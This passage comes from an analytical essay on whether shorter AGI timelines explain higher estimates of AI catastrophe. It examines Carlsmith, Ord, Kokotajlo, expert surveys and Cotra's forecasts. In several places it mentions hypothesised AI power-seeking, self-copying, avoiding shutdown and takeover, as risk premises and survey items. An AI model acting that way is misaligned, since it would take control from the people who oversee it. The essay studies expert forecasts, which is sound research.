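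He has not said what he would have answered before ChatGPT, but his old timeline gives a rough idea. According to the FAQ, he used to expect superhuman AI in 20 to 100 years. Suppose that meant a 2% chance within ten years and a 95% chance within a hundred, and that his new timeline means 50% and nearly 100%. If the other factors stay at 40%, the results are:

| Period covered | Old timeline | New timeline | Increase |
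|---|---|---|---|
| Next 10 years | 0.8% | 20% | 19 points |
| Next 100 years | 38% | 40% | 2 points |

All of this is a deadline effect. Bengio's ten-year figure could have risen from almost nothing to 20% even if his view of how dangerous superhuman AI is had never changed. There could also be a preparation effect, through P_D, if later arrival allowed better defences. But his formula covers only one period, so we can't tell from his answers how large that effect would be.

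A more recent ten-year estimate also depends on timelines. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Cotra's 2020 forecast gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2036. To reach a 10% chance of extinction by 2036, someone with that timeline would need to think transformative AI had at least a two-in-three chance of causing it. With Cotra's 2022 figure of 35%, a 29% chance would be enough.

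Hubinger also said that Anthropic still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Unless somebody produces a plan, that is a reason to expect a high risk if superintelligence is built, whatever the date. The Axios report gives no earlier estimate from him, so his comments show what his near-term estimate assumes but not what, if anything, changed his mind.

### Carlsmith's estimate doubled

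Unlike Hinton and Bengio, Carlsmith gave two written estimates for the same question. In April 2021, while working at Open Philanthropy, he published *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, in which he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. He called this estimate highly unstable. In a note added in May 2022, he wrote, without giving a reason, that his estimate had risen to above 10%.

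His method allows a partial answer anyway. He multiplied the probabilities of six premises, each one conditional on those before it:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%.

The first number is the chance that by 2070 developers will be able to build, at a feasible cost, AI that can plan and act strategically in the world. The second is the chance that they will have strong incentives to build it. The rest cover how hard such systems are to align, whether some of them seek power in damaging ways, whether this grows until humanity permanently loses control, and whether that would be an existential catastrophe.

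Only the first premise is directly about the timeline. If Carlsmith had become certain that developers could build such AI by 2070, his estimate would have risen to about 8%. A change in that premise alone can therefore explain at most three points of the increase, so he must also have raised at least one of the other five probabilities. For example, if he raised the first from 65% to 80%, the product of the other five had to rise from about 8% to at least 12.5%.

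That second increase might be a preparation effect. It might equally come from a more pessimistic view of AI companies, or from criticism that persuaded him his first numbers were too low. His multiplication doesn't show which of these explains the increase.

In a 2023 essay on predictable updating, Carlsmith discussed another way for an estimate to rise. He noticed that new AI systems affected him viscerally, even though he had already accepted in the abstract that they were coming. He thought this was a sign of error, because people who can predict that seeing more advanced AI will make them more worried should be more worried already.

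A consistent forecaster's present probability equals the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. Suppose someone puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 5%, but thinks there is a 50% chance of seeing very capable AI by 2030 and knows that seeing it would raise their estimate to 20%. Even if their estimate fell to zero otherwise, the average would be 0.5 × 20% = 10%, so their present 5% is too low.

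Some of the increases after GPT-3 and ChatGPT may have been late corrections of this kind. A forecaster who had always expected such systems but never felt the danger might shorten their timeline and raise their risk estimate in the same month, without the first change causing the second.

### Ord's 10% stayed the same

In 2020, Ord put the risk of catastrophe from unaligned AI over the next hundred years at 10%. In an interview that year, he said he had combined a roughly 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity with a roughly 20% chance that they would then lose control of their future.

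His timeline now looks much shorter than that. The 80% interval he published in 2026 runs from 3 to 100 years, which leaves only about 10% for transformative AI arriving later than a century from now. If arrival within a hundred years has gone from 50% to 90%, and the conditional risk is still 20%, the estimate should have risen from 10% to 18%. (Transformative AI is probably an easier milestone than something more intelligent than humanity, so 18% may be too high.)

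But Ord was still giving 10% in October 2023. In 2024 he reassessed the risks in *The Precipice*, weighing faster AI progress and a more intense race between companies against much greater attention from governments and the public. He does not seem to have replaced the 10% with a new figure.

If he would still say 10% with his present timeline, his conditional risk must have fallen by roughly half, to about 11%. Better governance or a change in the kind of AI that companies are building could explain the fall. Or he may not have recalculated his estimate.

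### Kokotajlo lowered his estimate

Kokotajlo has long expected AGI sooner than almost anyone else discussed here, and his median was 2027 both in 2023 and in early 2025. In 2023 his catastrophe estimate nevertheless fell from 85% to 70%. Asked why, he named several developments:

- Hinton and Bengio had said publicly that they were worried.
- The public and influential people had received warnings about AI better than he expected, including an open letter calling for a pause.
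- OpenAI and other large companies had repeated that superintelligence might come soon, that it might kill everyone and that governments should regulate it.
- Researchers had made some progress in interpretability and alignment. He did not think this came close to solving the problem, but it suggested that they were not on completely the wrong track.

Together these made it less likely that companies would insist AGI is safe and governments would believe them until it was too late. He still thought the most likely future was a bad one, in which governments pass rules that fail to gain significant time, perhaps because companies weaken them.

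AI had also advanced quickly during those months, and many other people shortened their timelines. Kokotajlo did not treat this progress as bad news because he had expected it. It was almost exactly on track for a scenario he had written in 2021, in which AI takes over in 2027. A year of fast progress can raise the estimate of someone who expected slow progress without changing his.

In the same discussion, however, he wrote that he would be much more optimistic if he thought timelines were longer. About two thirds of his remaining hope came from the possibility that people would agree not to build the dangerous kinds of AI for several years. Limited time was therefore a large part of why his estimate was as high as 70%, although a change in timeline was not why it had fallen. The drop also had something to do with time, because he had become more hopeful that regulation would delay dangerous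 AI.

Another participant in the discussion had seen much the same events and become more pessimistic. This person agreed that things were going better than expected, but said that two of the best futures had disappeared. In one, AI progress would have hit a wall before human level. In the other, companies and governments would have handled the danger especially well from the start. Losing the first shortens the timeline and losing the second raises the conditional risk, but the participant did not say how much each contributed to the pessimism.

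### When timelines lengthened

If short timelines raise a forecaster's risk estimate, the estimate should fall when the timeline gets longer. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, would make a good test because they lengthened their timelines in 2025 and shortened them again in 2026. Kokotajlo gave a catastrophe estimate of 70–80% in April 2025, when the scenario came out, but neither he nor Lifland appears to have published how his risk estimate changed after either revision.

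A rough calculation suggests that even a complete record might not show the effect of a change in timelines. If the conditional risk falls by one percentage point for each extra year, as McAleese guessed, a two-year delay would lower an estimate by two points. If it falls by three points a year, the estimate would drop by six. Either change would fit inside Kokotajlo's range of 70–80%, so he could have lowered his estimate exactly as the argument from lost time predicts and still have given the same range.

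The evidence behind the November 2026 timeline revision also pointed to a faster takeoff, so a higher risk estimate that month could have come from either the shorter timeline or the faster takeoff. Separating the two would require estimates, made before and after each revision, of the risk if AGI arrived in each of several years.

### How far to trust the reasons people give

Most of these explanations are retrospective, and people don't remember their earlier beliefs exactly. In June 2023 Bengio gave his old timeline as 20 to 100 years, but in July and August he described it as decades to centuries. He also called his new range of 5 to 20 years a 95% interval in June and a 90% interval in August. These small differences show that his old timeline is a recollection rather than a forecast he wrote down at the time. Hinton's earlier timeline of 30 to 50 years is also a recollection.

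The direction of cause is also uncertain. Bengio admits that before 2023 he was "somehow looking the other way" on misuse and catastrophe. He explains that researchers want to see their work as good for the world and find it painful to think it might be destructive. Believing AGI is far away makes that thought easier to avoid. His long timeline may therefore have been partly a result of not wanting to worry, as well as a reason for not worrying. He expects that cognitive biases still affect his thinking.

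Kokotajlo gave his reasons within months of changing his estimate, so he had less time to forget them or tidy them up. But he also said he had thought far more carefully about timelines than about his catastrophe estimate, which he called uncertain and unstable. When an estimate can easily move by ten points, the recent good news he listed may explain less of a 15-point change than it seems to.

The table sorts the cases by the reasons people gave and, where they gave none, by what their figures allow.

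| Person | Timeline | Catastrophe estimate | Reason given | Most likely type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 30–50 years or more, cut to 5–20 years by 2023 | No figure known before 2023, usually 10–20% since | Advantages of digital intelligence, and a problem that had come close | Common cause, with some attention effect (other reason) |
| Bengio | 20–100 years, cut to 5–20 years in 2023 | No earlier figure, about 20% in July 2023 | Nearness, less time to adapt, digital hardware, misuse and unsolved control | Deadline effect in a ten-year figure, plus preparation effect and common cause of unknown size |
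| LeCun | Shortened, according to Bengio | Below 0.01% in 2024 | People will build AI to be obedient | No rise to explain |
| Carlsmith | 65% by 2070 in 2021, later figure not stated | About 5% by 2070 in 2021, above 10% in 2022 | None given with the revision | At most three points of deadline effect, the rest unknown |
| Ord | About 50% within a century in 2020, about 90% in 2026 | 10% in 2020 and 2023 | Faster progress set against better governance | No rise to explain, possibly two effects that cancel |
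| Kokotajlo | Median of 2027 in 2023 and early 2025 | 85%, cut to 70% in 2023 | Public, expert and company response, and some research progress | Other reason |
| *AI 2027* authors | Later in 2025, earlier in 2026 | No matching revisions published | None | Cannot be sorted |

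## Do shorter timelines and higher estimates go together in surveys?

Surveys can reach many more people than the handful covered by personal histories. Organisers who ask each person for both an AGI date and a risk estimate can check whether those who expect AGI soonest also see the most danger, but few have done this.

The most direct result comes from the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in existential risk work. In February 2026 the organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, and for the year by which they gave AGI a 50% chance. They defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people. Fifty-nine attendees let the organisers publish their answers. The median risk was 25%, the mean was 34%, and the median AGI date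 was 2033. The correlation between date and risk was −0.25, so people with earlier dates tended to give higher risks, with many exceptions.

### What a correlation of −0.25 means

The square of a correlation is the share of the variance in one answer that a straight-line prediction from the other explains. Here that share is about 6%. The risk estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, with a standard deviation of 24.2 percentage points. If someone predicted each person's risk estimate from their AGI date, the errors would still have a standard deviation of 23.4 points.

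With only 59 respondents, the correlation is uncertain. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.48 to just above zero, so the data are compatible with a fairly strong link and, barely, with no link.

A weak correlation doesn't mean that a year makes little difference. The middle half of the dates fell between 2031 and 2036, which suggests a standard deviation of about four years. The best-fitting line then falls by roughly

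0.25 × 24.2 / 4 ≈ 1.5 percentage points

for each year of later arrival, which is more than the one point a year that McAleese guessed. The correlation is low partly because the dates are so close together, while the risks are spread over almost the whole scale. The slope is as uncertain as the correlation, though, and could be anything from zero to almost three points a year. It also compares different people, so it doesn't tell us how far any one of them would move if their own date changed.

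The deadline effect probably explains little of the link. The risk question runs to 2100 and nobody's 50% date was later than 2045, so nearly all respondents must think AGI will probably arrive before the deadline. If the link is real, it probably exists mostly because people with earlier dates give a higher conditional risk. They might do so because they think having less time before AGI is dangerous, or because they differ in some other way.

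Ambiguous wording may have hidden part of the link. The risk question didn't mention AI, and one respondent was thinking mostly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they did not think was necessarily bad. Several said they would have given earlier dates if the definition of AGI had left out physical work. Such noise pushes a measured correlation towards zero. For example, if 60% of the variance in each answer reflected what people believe and the rest was noise, the correlation between the underlying beliefs would be −0.25 / 0.6, or about −0.42. Even that correlation would account for only 17% of the variance.

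The choice of respondents could distort the result in either direction. Someone who thinks AGI is distant and fairly safe is unlikely to make a career of preventing an AI catastrophe. Suppose dates and risk estimates are unrelated in the population, with a quarter of people in each combination of near or far date and high or low risk. Everyone with a near date and a high risk estimate joins the field, half of those with only one of the two join, and nobody else does. Two thirds of the members with near dates then have high risk estimates, compared with all of the members with far dates. A survey of this field would find that later dates go with higher risk estimates. This kind of selection could therefore have hidden some of the link between shorter timelines and higher risk estimates at the summit.

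Social influence would do the opposite. If people pick up an AGI date and a risk estimate from the same friends and documents, the two will correlate even if nobody has reasoned from one to the other. One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular set of ideas, and had then recommended memos by central figures in the group. An organiser replied that attendees' votes soon decided which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading them.

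### Machine-learning researchers

AI Impacts surveys far more people, all researchers who have recently published at leading machine-learning venues, and asks mostly the same questions each time. Its date for HLMI is the year in which an aggregate of everyone's forecasts reaches 50%. Its risk questions include the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, the probability that this happens because people are unable to control advanced AI, and the probability that AI advances cause such an outcome within the next 100 years.

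| Survey | 50% date for HLMI | Risk from future AI advances | Risk from inability to control AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 or 2060 | Median 5% | Median 10%, mean 20.5% |
| 2023 | 2047 | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Median 10%, mean 19.4% |
| December 2024 | 2042 | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | Mean 18.2% for all three versions combined |

The 2024 figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, which AI Impacts published only in September 2026. Portfolio gives 2059 for the 2022 survey, but according to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *AI Impacts Survey*, the paper on the 2023 survey gives 2060.

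If shorter timelines were driving these risk estimates, the biggest rise should have come between 2022 and 2023, the period of ChatGPT and GPT-4, when the date moved 12 or 13 years earlier. But neither median moved, and the mean for the control question fell slightly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports that mean for both years. Only 162 people answered the question in 2022 and 661 in 2023, so the change in the mean is uncertain by about 4.5 points either way. A rise of three points could therefore have gone unnoticed, but not the 13-point rise that McAleese's rate of one point a year would predict.

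The median for the general question doubled from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024, when the HLMI date moved by only five years. The doubling exaggerates the change, because people like to answer in round numbers and a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few respondents raise their answers. In 2024, 51% of the answers to the three versions combined were 10% or more, so their median would have dropped below 10% if a couple of people in every hundred had answered lower. The mean for the general question rose from 16.2% to 18.3%. Another sign of growing concern is that the share of researchers who favoured much slower AI development over the next five years rose from 5% to 9%.

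Because the general question has no deadline, moving the HLMI forecast from 2047 to 2042 can't produce a deadline effect unless researchers have also become more confident that HLMI will arrive at all. The two extra points could come from a preparation effect, perhaps a delayed one, but researchers might also have become more worried about AI for reasons unrelated to its date.

Different people answered each AI Impacts survey, so small changes between surveys are hard to interpret. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) went to authors from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 AI Impacts expanded the survey to six venues, and the number of respondents grew from about 700 to 2,778. In 2024 about 10% of the people invited replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses after removing those from people invited by mistake. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading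 AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at these venues.

Surveying the same people twice would help answer this question. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler, Anderljung and colleagues, 2022) reports a small follow-up in 2019 with some respondents to the 2016 survey. Their aggregate date had moved later, from 2062 to 2076, but the change was not statistically significant. Newly contacted researchers held much the same views as the earlier respondents. So there is little sign that researchers as a whole were shortening their timelines in the years just before GPT-3.

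The dates also depend on how the question is worded. In 2024, researchers who estimated when machines could do every *occupation* gave a 50% date of 2098, 56 years later than the date for every *task*. The two milestones should be close together, since an occupation consists of tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of experts are prone to such framing effects. Someone whose date depends so heavily on the wording may not have a settled timeline on which to base a risk estimate.

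The 2014 expert survey, from which McAleese took the 18% average risk, also suggests that date and risk can move separately. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that the survey's median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040–2050, and that respondents saw about a one-in-three chance that the result would be bad or extremely bad. A decade later, the AI Impacts respondents gave a similar date and an almost identical average risk, although they had at least ten fewer years left to prepare. The samples and questions differ too much for a precise comparison, but the averages show no clear increase in risk as preparation time shrank.

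A poll from October 2026 shows more clearly that researchers can expect AGI soon without being generally pessimistic. The publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% thought AGI already existed and another 44% expected it within five years. But only 29% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be negative, and almost half expected it to be good. Even if that 29% all belonged to the 66% who thought AGI was already here or would arrive within five years, at least 37% of the sample held that view of AGI without expecting a negative effect. Still, 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

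### Safety researchers in 2021 and 2026

Nobody has repeated the summit survey, so its closest earlier equivalent is one that Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute ran in May 2021. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports answers from 44 of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. He asked how likely the future was to be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity didn't do enough technical safety research, and how likely because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%, respectively.

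| | Bensinger, May 2021 | Summit survey, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 44 people, mainly from AI safety groups and OpenAI | 59 summit attendees |
| Outcome | Future drastically less valuable than it could have been | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment |
| Cause | Too little safety research, or AI not doing what its deployers intended | Any |
| Deadline | None | 2100 |
| Median risk | 20% and 30% | 25% |
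| Mean risk | About 30% and 40% | 34% |
| Median AGI date | Not asked | 2033 |

The 2026 figures fall between the two sets of 2021 figures, although many people in the field had brought their dates forward by a decade or more in the meantime. This is weak evidence against a large preparation effect. The 2021 questions had no deadline and covered a broader outcome, which could have raised their answers relative to the summit question and hidden a real increase. The field's growth could also have hidden an increase, because newcomers might be less worried than the people who joined when hardly anyone took the subject seriously. On the other hand, the 2026 question covered causes other than AI, which could have raised its answers.

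Bensinger had overestimated how worried the field was. In 2017 he predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would give more than a 10% chance to a permanent loss of value from unsolved technical safety problems. In his survey, 11 of the 19 respondents from those organisations (58%) did so on the closest question. He thought changes in the field since 2017 probably explained part of the difference. One of his respondents gave AGI a 94% chance of ever arriving but put both risks at about 2%.

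The summit survey also predates METR's November report on AI progress at Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that safety researchers sounded much more alarmed afterwards. Paul Christiano, now on OpenAI's board but speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of someone overthrowing the government. Mother Jones calls that an outlier even in the AI safety community, where most people think such dangers are more likely a few years away. People who once worried about rogue superintelligence in perhaps a decade now worry about the next few years. Much of the added alarm could be a deadline effect, since the warnings cover such a short period.

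### Forecasters who agreed about AGI and disagreed about danger

The Forecasting Research Institute has studied the disagreement over AI risk in more depth than any survey. In 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave it 3%. The two groups often agreed about near-term AI progress.

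The tournament also included a rare direct test of how an earlier date affects a risk estimate. When superforecasters assumed that AGI or transformative AI would arrive by 2070, their median estimate of extinction by 2100 rose more than fourfold, from 0.225% to 1%. (The starting figure is lower than 0.38% because it comes from a separate survey of the participants.)

The deadline effect alone could produce this result, so it is weaker support for a link than it looks. A forecaster might think AI can cause extinction by 2100 only if AGI arrives by 2070, and put the risk at 1% in that case. An overall estimate of 0.225% then implies a 22.5% chance of AGI by 2070. If the forecaster is told to assume that AGI will arrive by then, the estimate rises to 1%, even though their view of how dangerous AGI is has not changed.

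*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project the institute ran in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed strongly about the risk. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 were concerned experts found through Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism movement. For eight weeks they read, made forecasts and argued with each other. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

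The medians at the end of the project were:

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Powerful AI here means AI that outperforms people at the cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. Dividing the second row by the first gives a rough conditional risk of 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group, which is about 170 times as high. If the sceptics had used the concerned group's probability of powerful AI by 2100, their risk estimate would have fallen very slightly.

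The groups may still have disagreed about when in the century powerful AI would come, and they certainly disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force in the world in 2045, and the sceptics expected this 405 years later. Some sceptics argued that AI would need strong physical abilities as well as cognitive ones, and that even very capable AI would leave a long tail of tasks to people. Timelines therefore mattered to the disagreement, but mainly the time between powerful AI and overwhelmingly powerful AI, which has more to do with takeoff than with the date of AGI.

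The 1,000-year figures fit this. With the longer deadline and a wider range of harms, the sceptics' 30% was not far below the concerned group's 40%. But those harms include the death of half the population and very low well-being, so a sceptic who gives 30% may expect something much less final than extinction. The definition of existential catastrophe was also too narrow to count a future in which billions of people live under AI rule, because it required extinction or a collapse of the world's population or economy lasting a million years.

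Rosenberg and colleagues identified three main sources of the gap besides the time it would take AI to far surpass people. The groups disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

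If timelines were the main source of disagreement, news about AI progress should bring the groups together. Rosenberg and colleagues asked the groups to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds about the risk. Questions about progress in many AI capabilities were poor candidates. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Even that answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average, or 1.2 points out of 22.7 for the median pair of opponents.

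The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20% during the project, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4. Six members lowered their estimates, and according to the Forecasting Research Institute, three of them attributed this to the attention that policymakers and the public were now giving to AI risk. GPT-4 was leading many people to expect AGI sooner, but it had made these three less worried, much as Kokotajlo had been that year.

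The institute later scored the tournament's near-term forecasts and found no clear relation between forecasters' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. Superforecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress, which is a good reason to distrust their predicted dates but doesn't show that their conditional risk estimates are too low. Someone can misjudge how fast AI will improve and still be right about how dangerous it will be.

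### A general factor of doom

Even if the correlation at the summit is real, it might not come from reasoning about time. In *Against a General Factor of Doom*, Heninger (2022) suspected that many people first decide how bad the future looks and then answer every specific question to match. He got the idea from a survey in which climate experts who expected severe damage, and had little confidence in current efforts to prevent it, were more opposed to geoengineering than their colleagues. He thought pessimists should be more willing to consider deliberately cooling the planet, and guessed that a general sense of doom was producing all three answers.

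Heninger listed nine questions about AI on which people's answers seemed to him to be correlated. They include when AGI will arrive, how abrupt takeoff will be, how hard it is to teach an AI values, and how hard it is to design and enforce good governance. Some pairs should be related, but it would be surprising if all of them were, because how hard it is to enforce a treaty has no obvious connection with how hard it is to teach values to a machine.

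A sense of doom could explain the summit result even if it were only moderately correlated with people's risk estimates and AGI dates. If those correlations were 0.5 and −0.5, and nothing else connected the estimates to the dates, the estimates and dates would correlate at 0.5 × −0.5 = −0.25.

Kokotajlo replied that timelines, takeoff speeds and catastrophe estimates *should* be heavily correlated, and that he was surprised the correlation wasn't stronger. He gave much the same reasons he had given Christiano, that shorter timelines leave less time to prepare and a fast takeoff leaves less time to react.

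Another commenter proposed a way to tell the two explanations apart. The view that developers could stumble into AGI with little warning would naturally make someone pessimistic about timelines, takeoff, alignment and coordination all at once. It would not explain why the same people also tend to believe that:

- warning shots will not change anyone's behaviour at all
- somebody will put huge resources into AGI even if others make serious efforts to stop it
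- narrow AI has no strategic importance
- computing power will keep getting cheaper at about the current rate.

Kokotajlo agreed that these four beliefs should be only mildly related to timelines and takeoff, and that someone should measure how closely people's answers correlate. A strong correlation among them would be evidence of a general factor of doom. The summit survey can't show whether such a factor exists, because it had only one question about risk and one about AGI dates.

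Heninger made a quick check of data from the 2022 AI Impacts survey. He compared three pairs of answers, including the probability of extinction through loss of control against the probability of human-level AI within ten years, and none looked correlated. He was not sure whether this meant that the researchers had several detailed models of the future or not even a simple one. The check was informal, but it covers almost exactly the link in question and fits what happened to the survey's averages between 2022 and 2023. Machine-learning researchers don't seem to connect how soon human-level AI will arrive with how dangerous it will be in the way that many safety researchers do.

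### Differences between groups

Selection matters even more in comparisons between groups. The summit attendees expected AGI in 2033 and gave a median risk of 25%, while the AI Impacts respondents expected it in 2042 and gave a median risk of 10%. The difference in risk estimates may not come from the difference in timelines, because the people who become AI safety leaders are those who believe AI is dangerous, whatever their timelines.

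Survey estimates can depend heavily on who responds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the self-selected audience at a Harvard University event gave a mean risk of 50.5% before the event started. The organisers had slightly reworded the general question from the AI Impacts survey, where the mean in 2023 was 16.2%. The 34-point difference is far larger than any change between AI Impacts surveys. The rewording and the gap of more than two years may explain some of it, but much of it probably reflects who chose to attend.

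Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found two clusters of belief. Experts in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future AI will have no goals of its own, that people can always turn it off and that others exaggerate the risk of catastrophe. Experts in the other cluster see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent and expect it to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

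He also reports a strong correlation between "timelines" and concern about risk. But he asked when people *should* build AGI, so the correlation shows only that worried people want it later. The survey item closest to a question about expected dates was the statement that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Forty-two per cent agreed, and answers to this item correlated strongly with respondents' other beliefs. But someone could reject that statement because they expect AGI soon, or because they think a danger 50 years away is worth worrying about now.

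### Common causes

The success of deep learning is the most plausible common cause of shorter timelines and higher risk estimates. Developers train a neural network instead of writing the rules it follows, find out afterwards what it can do, and often can't explain how it does it. Before 2020 a person could reasonably expect that AGI would require a theory of intelligence, and that anyone who had one would also know how to control the result. Each time scaling produces a new ability without such a theory, that expectation becomes less plausible, and AGI looks both closer and more dangerous.

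Shorter timelines and higher catastrophe estimates can go together even if having less time to prepare doesn't affect the risk. For example, a forecaster might consider two possibilities. If scaling opaque networks is enough to produce AGI, it has a 70% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 30% risk of causing a catastrophe whenever it arrives. If AGI needs a new theory, the chance of arrival within 20 years is 20% and the risk is 10%.

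| Probability that scaling is enough | AGI within 20 years | Catastrophe given AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 14% |
| 60% | 50% | 22% |

A forecaster who moves from the first row to the second after seeing GPT-3 shortens their timeline and raises their conditional risk estimate by eight points. In a survey of people who differed only in how much they trusted scaling, shorter timelines would correlate almost perfectly with higher risk estimates. But none of these people thinks the time until AGI itself affects the risk, so they would have no reason to lower their estimates if a government delayed AGI by ten years without changing how developers build it.

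Field's results fit this explanation, though his sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI was 3.57, compared with 2.40 for academics and 2.29 for people in industry. The safety researchers were also the group that disagreed most strongly that people exaggerate the catastrophic risks.

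Competition is a common cause more closely tied to time. It shortens timelines by bringing in money and making companies work faster, and it also gives them a reason to skimp on testing. Less time to prepare and less testing both raise the risk, but only the first is a preparation effect.

A common cause can also weaken the correlation if the progress that shortens timelines also makes AI seem safer. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, a researcher impressed by how well ChatGPT and GPT-4 followed instructions could have expected HLMI 13 years sooner and kept the same risk estimate. The flat medians would then hide the effect of having less time to prepare, because the reassurance offset it. Most of the researchers may also never have thought the date had much to do with the danger.

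## How many percentage points can shorter timelines add to an estimate?

The probability of catastrophe by a deadline is the sum of f(t) × r(t) over the years up to that deadline, where f(t) is the chance that AGI first arrives in year t and r(t) is the risk of catastrophe if it does. Cotra's two forecasts give f(t) before and after a large revision, and several people have published guesses at r(t). These are enough to estimate roughly how much a shorter timeline can add.

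### The deadline effect in Cotra's forecasts

The table applies a 20% risk of catastrophe, regardless of when transformative AI arrives, to the old and new arrival forecasts in Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). Because the risk is fixed, any rise in the estimate comes from transformative AI being more likely to arrive before the estimate's cutoff date.

| Deadline | Chance of arrival, 2020 forecast | Chance of arrival, 2022 forecast | Catastrophe by the deadline | Rise |
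|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 15% | 35% | 3% → 7% | 4 points |
| 2050 | 50% | 60% | 10% → 12% | 2 points |
| None, if arrival is certain eventually | 100% | 100% | 20% → 20% | 0 points |

When the risk is the same in every year, the deadline effect is

r × [F₁(X) − F₀(X)],

where F₀(X) and F₁(X) are the old and new chances that AGI arrives by the deadline X. The effect shrinks for distant deadlines because both chances approach the same ceiling, the probability that AGI ever arrives.

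The effect is also small for very near deadlines, since even a short timeline gives AGI little chance of arriving next month. In percentage points, it is largest for deadlines around the years when AGI is most likely to arrive. Shifting a distribution d years earlier raises the chance of arrival by year X by roughly d times the yearly probability around X. Cotra's 2022 forecast gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2040, up from about 25% if we draw a straight line between her 2020 figures. The catastrophe estimate for 2040 would therefore have risen from 5% to 10%, a bigger rise than for 2036 or 2050. In proportion, the estimate for 2036, the nearest deadline in the table, still rises most, since it more than doubles while the 2050 estimate grows by a fifth.

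The rise for 2050 is small partly because Cotra's revised forecast slows sharply after 2040. Her probability that transformative AI will have arrived rises by an average of almost 4 points a year between 2036 and 2040, but by only 1 point a year in the 2040s. Some readers thought this slowdown was too steep, and she answered that spending on training was growing quickly from a low level and could not keep growing at that rate, so if transformative AI had not arrived by the 2040s or 2050s, the chance of it arriving in any given year would fall. If she had given 75% by 2050 instead of 60%, the estimate would have risen from 10% to 15%.

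All these figures scale with the conditional risk. Cotra's revision adds one point to the 2036 estimate if that risk is 5% instead of 20%, and 12 points if it is 60%.

An estimate for "the next ten years" can rise without anyone revising a timeline, because the period moves forward with the calendar. Cotra's 2022 forecast implied about a 22% chance of transformative AI by 2032. It also gave about 10% by 2026 and 35% by 2036. Someone who still used it in 2026, and knew that transformative AI had not arrived, would give (35 − 10) / (100 − 10), or 28%, for the following ten years. With a 20% conditional risk, their ten-year catastrophe estimate would have risen from 4.3% to 5.6%.

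### McAleese's point a year

To calculate a preparation effect, we need to know how r(t) changes with the date. McAleese started his 2022 model by asking how likely a catastrophe would be if somebody built superintelligence that day. If nobody had ever worked on alignment, he thought the risk could be 90% or more. Ord's estimate was 10%, but he assumed a great deal of future work on alignment. McAleese reasoned that the risk in 2022 must lie between the two, because researchers had done some of that work but not much, and he chose 50%.

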